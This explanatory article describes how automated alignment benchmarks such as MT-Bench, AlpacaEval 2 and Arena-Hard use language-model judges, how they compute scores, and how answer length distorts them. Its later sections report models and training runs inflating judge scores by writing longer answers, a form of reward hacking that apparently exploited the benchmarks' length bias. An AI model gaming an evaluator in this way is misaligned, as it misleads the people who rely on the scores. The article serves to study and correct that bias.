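# Automated benchmarks for comparing alignment methods in language models, and how far their results are valid

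## What is being compared, and why is a language model used as the judge?

An automated alignment benchmark is a test in which a language model answers a fixed list of prompts and a second language model, the judge, marks the answers. Researchers use these tests to compare alignment methods, the training procedures meant to make a model follow instructions and behave as people want. Papers that propose a new method usually use MT-Bench, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. Researchers use a model as the judge because asking people which answers they prefer is slow and expensive, while a model can estimate their preferences within minutes for a few dollars.

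### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with another question instead of an answer, because one question often follows another on web pages.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for closing the gap and applies it to OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the base model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the fine-tuned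 model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the fine-tuned model toward answers that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general.

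Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. RLHF is only one way to do it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning is necessary. Their method, DPO, uses the same kind of pairs, and each training step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO also uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it.

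DPO is simple enough that many variants soon followed. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) dropped the frozen copy, scored each answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total, and required the preferred answer to lead by a set margin. It compared the result with DPO and four other methods (IPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO), mainly on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The claim in a paper like this is about a training procedure, but the evidence comes from a handful of models trained with it.

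### Why no answer key will do

Some tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, need no judge because a program can check the answers against a key. But such exams can miss what alignment changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports several models' scores on MMLU and on open-ended questions judged by GPT-4. LLaMA-13B, a base model, got 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 out of 10 from the judge. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned on only about 3,000 conversations, got 37.3 on MMLU and 5.95 from the judge. The exam ranks the base model higher, although it is close to useless as an assistant.

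Open-ended prompts have no answer key. One question in MT-Bench, for example, calls for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and many different posts would be good. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, so a good post that shares few words with the reference would score badly. Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that they have the same problem, because it is hard to collect references that cover all the valid answers.

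People can mark such answers, and a single round of human marking is affordable. *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, reports that having crowd-workers evaluate one model on 805 prompts cost $242. But developing a method takes many rounds. The main results of Meng and colleagues cover 28 models (four starting points, each with supervised fine-tuning alone and with six preference methods). Evaluating them all at that rate would cost about $6,800, before any of the trial runs needed to tune the settings. Human marking is also slower. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take a little over ten hours, while the same number from one of its GPT-4 judges cost $13.60 and take about 24 minutes.

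Zheng and colleagues proposed using GPT-4 in place of human raters and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. They attributed this to RLHF, which had already trained such models to match human preferences. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the comparison somewhat circular, because the judge was trained on the same sort of data that the methods under test use. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against replacing people with the judge in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

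### One question, three ways of judging

Zheng and colleagues illustrate how judging works with an arithmetic problem. Two assistants had to calculate the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One answered $115 and the other $295, but both were wrong because the total is $280.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and both answers, writes a short explanation, and names the better answer or declares a tie. In one comparison, on an arithmetic question, GPT-4 chose the answer $295 and called it accurate. It listed the three subtotals correctly in its explanation, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question on its own, it correctly answered $280. They concluded that the answers it was shown had misled it.

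In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models, since ten models produce 45 pairs per prompt but only ten answers. However, the ratings may miss small differences between two good answers, and they may shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the judge's prompt, here $280, and can be combined with either of the other two forms. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the solution beforehand, without seeing the assistants' answers. On ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Twenty verdicts is a small sample, but the drop is hard to attribute to chance. A reference helps little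 with the blog post about Hawaii, because there is no solution to supply.

Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is good. Both bookstore answers were wrong, so even a judge that did the arithmetic correctly would have had to call a tie or pick the one closer to correct. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) criticizes rankings in general for this limitation. GPT-4's rating of 1162 showed that it was stronger than a rival with a lower rating, but not whether it made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

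### From verdicts to scores

The simplest way to turn many comparisons into one number is the win rate. Every tested model answers the same prompts as a fixed baseline model, and the judge compares the two answers to each prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model. Some benchmarks use a finer version, in which the judge gives a probability for each prompt and the win rate is the average:

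win rate = 100 × average over prompts of P(judge prefers the tested model's answer)

If a model's probabilities of beating the baseline on four prompts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, averaging them gives a win rate of 60%, while counting wins gives three out of four, or 75%. With either method, a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 60% into 40%.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that the win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only measure of a model that respects both the preferences in comparison data and how often each prompt and answer occurs. That is a good argument for using it. But by their definition, a win rate also depends on the prompts, the baseline and the judge, so changing any of these can change the win rate even if the model stays the same.

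With many models and no common baseline, statisticians use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

The formula depends only on differences in strength. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The formula turns these into strength gaps of 0.405 and 0.847, which add up to about 1.25. This gives A about a 0.78 chance of beating C, even though nobody has compared the two. Adding the gaps is an assumption that real preferences can violate, since C may be good at exactly the things A does badly. RLHF reward models and DPO usually use the same formula in training, but with strengths for single answers instead of whole models.

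The best-known use of Bradley-Terry strengths is the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast while the names were visible.

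Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the founders chose comparisons because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading scale. Later evidence supports their choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so people had become harder to please. They still ranked the models the same way, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

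*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025. The site is the usual reference for what people prefer, though Dubois and colleagues call it only a "silver standard", since internet voters may judge an answer more by its surface features than by its factual accuracy. Using the site is also too costly for daily development, so the automated benchmarks try to predict its ranking.

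### What a score measures

In psychological testing, reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. AlpacaEval's documentation includes a mock judge that always picks the longer answer. This judge is perfectly reliable because it never changes its verdict, but it isn't a valid measure of quality because it considers only length. Even so, it agrees with the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater.

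A score must therefore be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows how low reliability limits validity. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63, because noise in the test lowers the correlation.

Validity also requires some agreement on what the test should measure. The usual definition comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021), which calls a model aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful model makes a real attempt at the task, without padding, and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory answers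 and declines to assist with dangerous acts. These aims conflict when someone wants help with something harmful, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that all three are partly subjective. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives harmlessness as an example of a goal with a contested definition.

The standard judge prompt in MT-Bench lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Accuracy covers part of honesty, but the list does not include harm, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety.

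### From a higher score to a better method

Meng and colleagues presented typical evidence for a new method. They further trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct with DPO and another with SimPO.

| Benchmark | Starting model | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
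| MT-Bench, GPT-4 rating | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. On this measure, the small SimPO model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, which scored 40.5. From these and similar results in other settings, Meng and colleagues concluded that SimPO is the more effective method.

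A higher score shows that a method aligns models better only if several conditions hold, and any one of them can fail on its own. The gap between SimPO and DPO has to be larger than the differences that would arise by chance from using other prompts, running the judge again or training with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The judge must have preferred the answers for their content, and not for their length, their place in the prompt or their similarity to its own writing. Its preferences have to match people's on the kinds of prompts that people bring to an assistant. And people have to prefer answers that are correct and safe as well as pleasant to read.

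Even if all of that holds, the result is about two models. It supports a conclusion about the two methods only if the gain comes from the new training objective, and not from better training pairs, a luckier choice of starting model or more thorough tuning. Meng and colleagues tuned the rival methods too, and found that tuning was crucial for all of them.

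## How do the main benchmarks turn answers into a score?

Meng and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models, one with SimPO and one with DPO. Their scores differed by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, and were equal on MT-Bench. The benchmarks use different prompts, give the judge different material alongside each answer, and calculate scores from the judge's verdicts in different ways. Each of these choices affects how large a gap looks.

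### MT-Bench: an average of 160 grades

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. In one writing question, the user requests a travel post about Hawaii, then writes, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." In a math question, the user defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that answers the first turn correctly already has the answer to the second.

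The tested model answers the first message and then the second, with its first answer in context. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and grades each answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the 160 grades, with no baseline for comparison. A gap of 0.1 between two models is a total of 16 grade points. It could come from one extra point on each of 16 answers, or from two answers on which one model got a 9 and the other a 1.

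On MT-Bench, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 in 2023 and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, which leaves only about one point on the scale for models better than GPT-4. Small models also tie often. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven preference optimization methods on Llama 3 8B. Three of them tied for first place on MT-Bench at 6.9, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ran from 19.6 to 22.7. That three-point gap may be partly noise, so the tie doesn't prove that MT-Bench missed a real difference.

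### Why the judge sees the whole conversation

Many of the second messages make no sense alone. One asks the model to explain "them" again as if to a five-year-old, where "them" refers to economic policies from the first turn. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns into separate judge prompts, but GPT-4 then had trouble locating the earlier answer that the second turn referred to, and in one documented case it reached a wrong verdict as a result. Such errors became much rarer when they put the whole conversation into one prompt and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

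With this solution, the judge has read the first answer by the time it grades the second, so a poor first answer may lower both grades. The model also carries its own mistakes into its second answer, as it would in the f(x) example if it got f(2) wrong. The 160 grades are therefore not independent.

Two turns can show whether a model can revise or build on its own text, which no single prompt can test. The second turn added information in the 2023 study, where people preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often in the second turn than in the first. But the second message is fixed in advance, so if a model responds to an unclear request with a question, as a good assistant sometimes should, the next message doesn't answer it. The conversation is also too short to show whether a model still follows an instruction from eight messages ago or remembers a detail the user mentioned in passing.

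*MultiChallenge*, by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), tests models in conversations of up to ten turns and scores only the last answer. Some conversations begin with an instruction that the model must still follow at the end. Others require the model to use a personal detail from an earlier message, edit a document through several versions without mixing them up, or stay consistent with its earlier statements when the user pushes back.

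MultiChallenge also gives the judge a yes-or-no question written for each conversation, whereas a 1-to-10 rating leaves the judge to decide what matters. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, for example, the question could be whether the suggested recipe is free of nuts. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average pass rate of 41.4%, although leading models had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn tests. The earlier turns are still scripted, so every model continues the same conversation. This makes the comparison fair but removes the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes.

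### AlpacaEval 2: the average of 805 probabilities

AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions, which *AlpacaFarm* assembled from five existing test sets. Dubois and colleagues say the selection was meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model from Stanford. Most of the instructions are simple requests that need no specialist knowledge.

AlpacaEval 2 compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo sees each pair of answers in random order and names the better one with a single token. The software scores each pair using the probabilities the judge assigned to the two possible tokens, so a close call might enter the average as 0.55 and a clear win as 0.98. The average over all instructions is the win rate, which a regression then adjusts for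 answer length.

Using the judge's probability instead of only its verdict takes no extra computation and retains more information. But the probability measures only the judge's confidence, so a preference for a wrong answer moves the score more when the judge is more confident.

When a benchmark's baseline is much stronger or weaker than the models being tested, real differences between them can shrink to about a percentage point in win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising a model's strength by 0.2 lifts its win rate from 50% to 55%, but only from 5% to 6%, or from 95% to about 96%. GPT-4 Turbo was a strong baseline in early 2024, so nearly every model lost most comparisons. Before length control, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 29.0%, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 22.1%, and Alpaca 7B had 2.6%.

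### Arena-Hard: selecting the prompts

*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, built to tell strong models apart. LMSYS measured this by separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs and Arena-Hard 87.4%. Part of that improvement comes from harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) named the procedure for finding them BenchBuilder in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*.

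BenchBuilder started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. It turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped prompts with similar embeddings into clusters. GPT-4 Turbo then named each cluster's topic, which produced more than 4,000 topics.

Next, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven criteria it met: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Each cluster's score was the average of its prompts' scores. Clusters about game development or mathematical proofs scored high, while one named "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. LMSYS kept 250 clusters with an average of at least 6 and drew two prompts at random from each to make the 500 prompts of version 0.1.

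Clustering, which is meant to guarantee variety, can group prompts by superficial resemblance. The public dataset, *arena hard auto v0.1*, has a topic called "ABC Sequence Puzzles & Groups" with two prompts. One asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters, and the other is a C++ exercise about swapping cards marked a, b and c. The benchmark also draws the same number of prompts from every cluster, so a topic with thousands of users counts no more than a rare one. The resulting hard prompts are varied but don't represent what people usually ask.

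LMSYS tested whether the seven criteria were useful by comparing GPT-4's and Llama 70B's answers to 50 prompts at each score level. The higher the score, the more often GPT-4 won. This supports the claim that the selected prompts separate models better. It doesn't show that people would agree with the verdicts, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and had also helped to score the prompts. LMSYS acknowledged that using language models to select prompts could bias the benchmark.

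### Arena-Hard: from verdicts to a win rate

The baseline in version 0.1 is GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge sees the prompt and both models' answers. It first writes its own answer, then compares the models' answers and picks one of five labels: A is much better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better. It then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, to cancel out any preference for either position. With 500 prompts, that makes 1,000 judgments per model.

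LMSYS fits a Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and converts each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline. Every judgment involves the same baseline, so a model's strength depends only on its own record, and the result is a weighted share of wins:

win rate = 100 × weighted wins / (weighted wins + weighted losses)

According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a "much better" verdict counts as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose a model's 1,000 judgments consist of 100 strong wins, 250 slight wins, 150 ties, 300 slight losses and 200 strong losses. Its weighted wins are 300 + 250 + 75 = 625 and its weighted losses are 600 + 300 + 75 = 975, so its win rate is 625 / 1,600, or 39.1%. If the five labels instead had evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the same judgments would average 43.8%.

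The difference can be much larger for a strong model. LMSYS reported 82.6% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists the same model at 68.5%, using GPT-4's verdicts against the same baseline but recording them on an evenly spaced scale. The scoring rule probably explains most of the 14-point difference.

The extra weight is defensible because a serious error should lower a model's score more than slightly clumsy wording, and LMSYS found that the weight helped to separate models. But LMSYS could have chosen a number other than three, and the weight's effect depends on how often the judge rates one answer much better than the other. Claude 3 Opus rarely did so when LMSYS tried it as the judge, even when it had identified an error. With such a judge, the triple weight seldom applies, which should pull scores toward 50%.

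### Arena-Hard v2.0

By 2025 the old baseline had become too easy to beat. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and adds 250 creative-writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) prints full results for both parts. The rows fixed at exactly 50.0 are the baselines, OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

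Yorke found that the Arena-Hard v2.0 documentation names Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge configuration, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1, which the documentation lists as the alternative for users of OpenAI's interface. Style control statistically adjusts scores for length and formatting. A score labeled only "Arena-Hard v2.0" could therefore come from either judge, with or without the adjustment.

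By Yorke's count, the 500 hard prompts cover only coding (253) and mathematics (247). Results on the creative-writing prompts can be very different. In the style-controlled results of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 51.3% and 51.1% on the hard prompts, but 50.0% and 75.7% on creative writing. Some of that gap may reflect the judge's preferences, but a paper that reports only one of the two parts leaves out a lot of information.

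When style control is fitted jointly across models, adding or removing other models can also shift a model's score slightly, even though its own answers and verdicts stay the same. To check her set-up, Yorke ran a joint fit that included the published judgments of 27 other models, and got 48.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, close to the project's own 48.6%.

### WildBench's checklists

WildBench, by Lin and colleagues (2024), took 1,024 tasks from real conversations between people and chatbots. Its main addition is a checklist for each task, with a handful of questions about what a good answer should contain. The judge consults the checklist before it rates an answer from 1 to 10 or compares it with a baseline's answer. This makes verdicts easier to inspect, because a reader can see which points the judge was supposed to consider. But language models drafted the checklists, so a requirement they left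 out could also be missing from the judge's instructions.

### One prompt and two answers in all three benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues present a conversation about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user's second message asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, gave three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 compared the two answers and chose Vicuna's, describing it as "relevant and accurate".

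Vicuna's answer is clearly better, but it wrongly suggests that bond purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive. Such purchases normally push interest rates down. The grades and verdicts below are invented to show how each benchmark would process these two answers.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 reads and scores each model's conversation separately. It might give LLaMA's answer a 2 and Vicuna's an 8. Each model's average covers 160 scores, so this 6-point difference adds about 0.04 to the gap between the averages. If GPT-4 lowered Vicuna's score to 5 for the error about interest rates, the answer would add half as much.

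AlpacaEval 2 has only single-turn prompts, so the question itself would have to mention the bond purchases. The judge compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, so here too the two answers are not compared directly. It might give LLaMA's answer a 0.01 probability of being better and Vicuna's a 0.10. Averaged over the 805 prompts, that difference adds about 0.01 percentage points to the gap in win rates. The two answers were two thirds of the scale apart on MT-Bench but would be less than a tenth apart on AlpacaEval 2, because both clearly lose to a much stronger model.

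Arena-Hard would also compare each answer with the baseline's, but the judge would first answer the question itself. If the judge wrote that borrowing becomes cheaper, it would be more likely to spot Vicuna's error. LLaMA's answer might lose strongly in both orders, for six weighted losses, while Vicuna's might lose strongly in one order and slightly in the other, for four. Neither answer would add a win. BenchBuilder would probably have discarded this question anyway, since it needs some domain knowledge but little problem-solving.

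### The benchmarks side by side

The costs in the table are LMSYS's figures from April 2024.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Prompts | Judge | Baseline | Judgments and cost per model | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | General answer quality over two turns | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | None | 160, about $10 | Differences between strong models; longer conversations |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Preference on simple requests | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 805, about $10 | Hard technical tasks; follow-up questions |
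| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Preference on hard, mostly technical requests | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1,000, about $25 | Everyday requests; follow-up questions |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Preference on coding and math, and separately on creative writing | 500 + 250 | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | 1,500, cost depends on the judge | Most other kinds of request |

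None of the four benchmarks has a separate score for harmlessness, so a model could become more willing to help with dangerous requests and keep the same score on all of them.

### What papers still report in 2026

New papers on alignment methods still use these benchmarks, including older versions that have been replaced. Qu and colleagues tested their variant of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench in October 2026. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three main benchmarks, including version 0.1 of Arena-Hard.

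Researchers still use old versions partly because doing so lets them reuse earlier results. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* reuses a training dataset from the SimPO study and argues that a comparison with SimPO is indirectly a comparison with every method in that study. This saves a lot of computing, but the indirect comparison is valid only if the set-ups match.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses 805 instructions in the style of AlpacaEval, but compares the answers with those of text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that was the baseline in AlpacaEval's first version. Modern models should beat it easily, so their scores are likely to cluster near the top. The paper averages its results over four seeds, which is more than many others do.

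*SPARD* (2026) reports results on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, using GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline instead of the project's own choices. To support the benchmark, it cites 2024 work reporting a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. That figure predates version 2.0, so it was not measured on these prompts or with this judge and baseline.

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* also replaces the judge, using the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. For AlpacaEval 2, it reports results from both the standard set-up and the Llama judge, and marks the Llama results with an asterisk. Readers can compare the unmarked scores with those in earlier papers, but the marked scores only with others from the same judge.

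## How is answer length separated from answer quality?

A model can score much higher on AlpacaEval by writing more, without further training. Dubois and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions twice, asking first for concise answers and then for as much detail as possible. The judge compared both sets with the model's ordinary answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, which put it ahead of Mixtral 8x7B's ordinary answers at 18.3%.

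The judge may still have been right, because detailed answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as favoring longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer, better or more accurate. They tested for it with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new list in front of the old one, so that five items became ten. As judges, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two.

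In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) lengthened answers by pasting three copies of the same answer in a row. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won. A strong judge therefore seems to reward things that usually come with length, such as extra information, rather than length itself. Because they usually occur together, the two are hard to separate.

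### Why preference optimization tends to lengthen answers

People who compare answers choose the longer one slightly more often, and training can turn this small tendency into a large one. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that the answers people preferred were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset and 8% longer in a dataset of summaries. After DPO training on these pairs, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

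If the preferred answers in DPO's training pairs are mostly longer, the model can easily learn to write more, because length alone identifies the preferred answer in most pairs. DPO also adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 3 to the total for a 300-token answer but only 1 for a 100-token answer. SimPO uses the average per token, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as a direct remedy. Park and colleagues' R-DPO instead makes smaller updates on pairs whose preferred answer is longer.

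In RLHF, the tendency toward longer answers enters through the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions from web sources, and its answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that the improvement in reward among these accounted for only 2% of the total gain. On technical questions the figure was 53%, so length explained only part of the gain there.

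They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for normal RLHF. On dialogue data, the length-only model won 64% and normal RLHF won 63%. The simulated raters may have favored length, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer texts and won only 48% on the first dataset and 52% on the dialogue data. Training on length alone must have changed the answers in other ways too.

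Repeated training can make the bias toward longer answers worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model chose the preferred answers for its own next round of training, and these averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected answers.

Alignment training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) started from an instruction-tuned model whose Arena-Hard answers averaged 580 tokens. DPO shortened them to 533 tokens and raised the win rate from 37.6% to 54.0%, while SimPO shortened them to 505 and raised it to 54.9%. Readers therefore can't assume that a higher win rate came from longer answers, and need to see the answer lengths.

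### The length-controlled win rate

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the terms are:

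model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / standard deviation of this difference)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term is a difference in strength, and on its own it would give the Bradley-Terry formula. In the instruction term, γ_x stands for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values let difficulty affect models differently.

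The division in the length term puts the length difference on a standard scale. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means the two answers are equally long. Tanh then levels off toward 1 for large positive values and −1 for large negative ones, because an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model.

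The software estimates the difficulties once from all models on the leaderboard, then fits the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the controlled win rate, it sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of logistic(model term + instruction term)

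As an invented example without the instruction term, suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.41, which gives a raw win rate of about 60%. With the length term set to zero, the sum is −0.2 and the win rate is about 45%, so the model would lose to the baseline at equal length.

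If the answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would be 64%. Without the tanh it would be 80%.

The regression estimates φ from how the verdicts vary over the 805 instructions, and it has no data on the same answer at two lengths. If a model writes more on the topics where its answers are best, some of that quality will look like an effect of length. If nearly all its answers are longer than the baseline's, the prediction for equal length is an extrapolation from few examples.

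### What the correction changed

The table shows scores with the concise prompt, no added prompt and the verbose prompt, in that order.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 |

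GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Gameability, which Dubois and colleagues define as the normalized standard deviation of the scores across the three prompts, fell from 26% to 10%.

The improvement varies more between models than that figure suggests. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range only narrowed from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Length-controlled scores are higher for these models, so a range of the same size counts for less after normalization. The remaining differences could be leftover bias, or the detailed answers could have been better.

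The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO averaged 2,616 characters per answer, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus. The Mistral model had the higher raw win rate, 34.9% to 29.0%, but after the correction Claude led 40.4% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were even shorter than Claude's, climbed 20 places.

Open models trained with RLHF or similar methods fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. This could have happened unintentionally, since preference optimization often lengthens answers.

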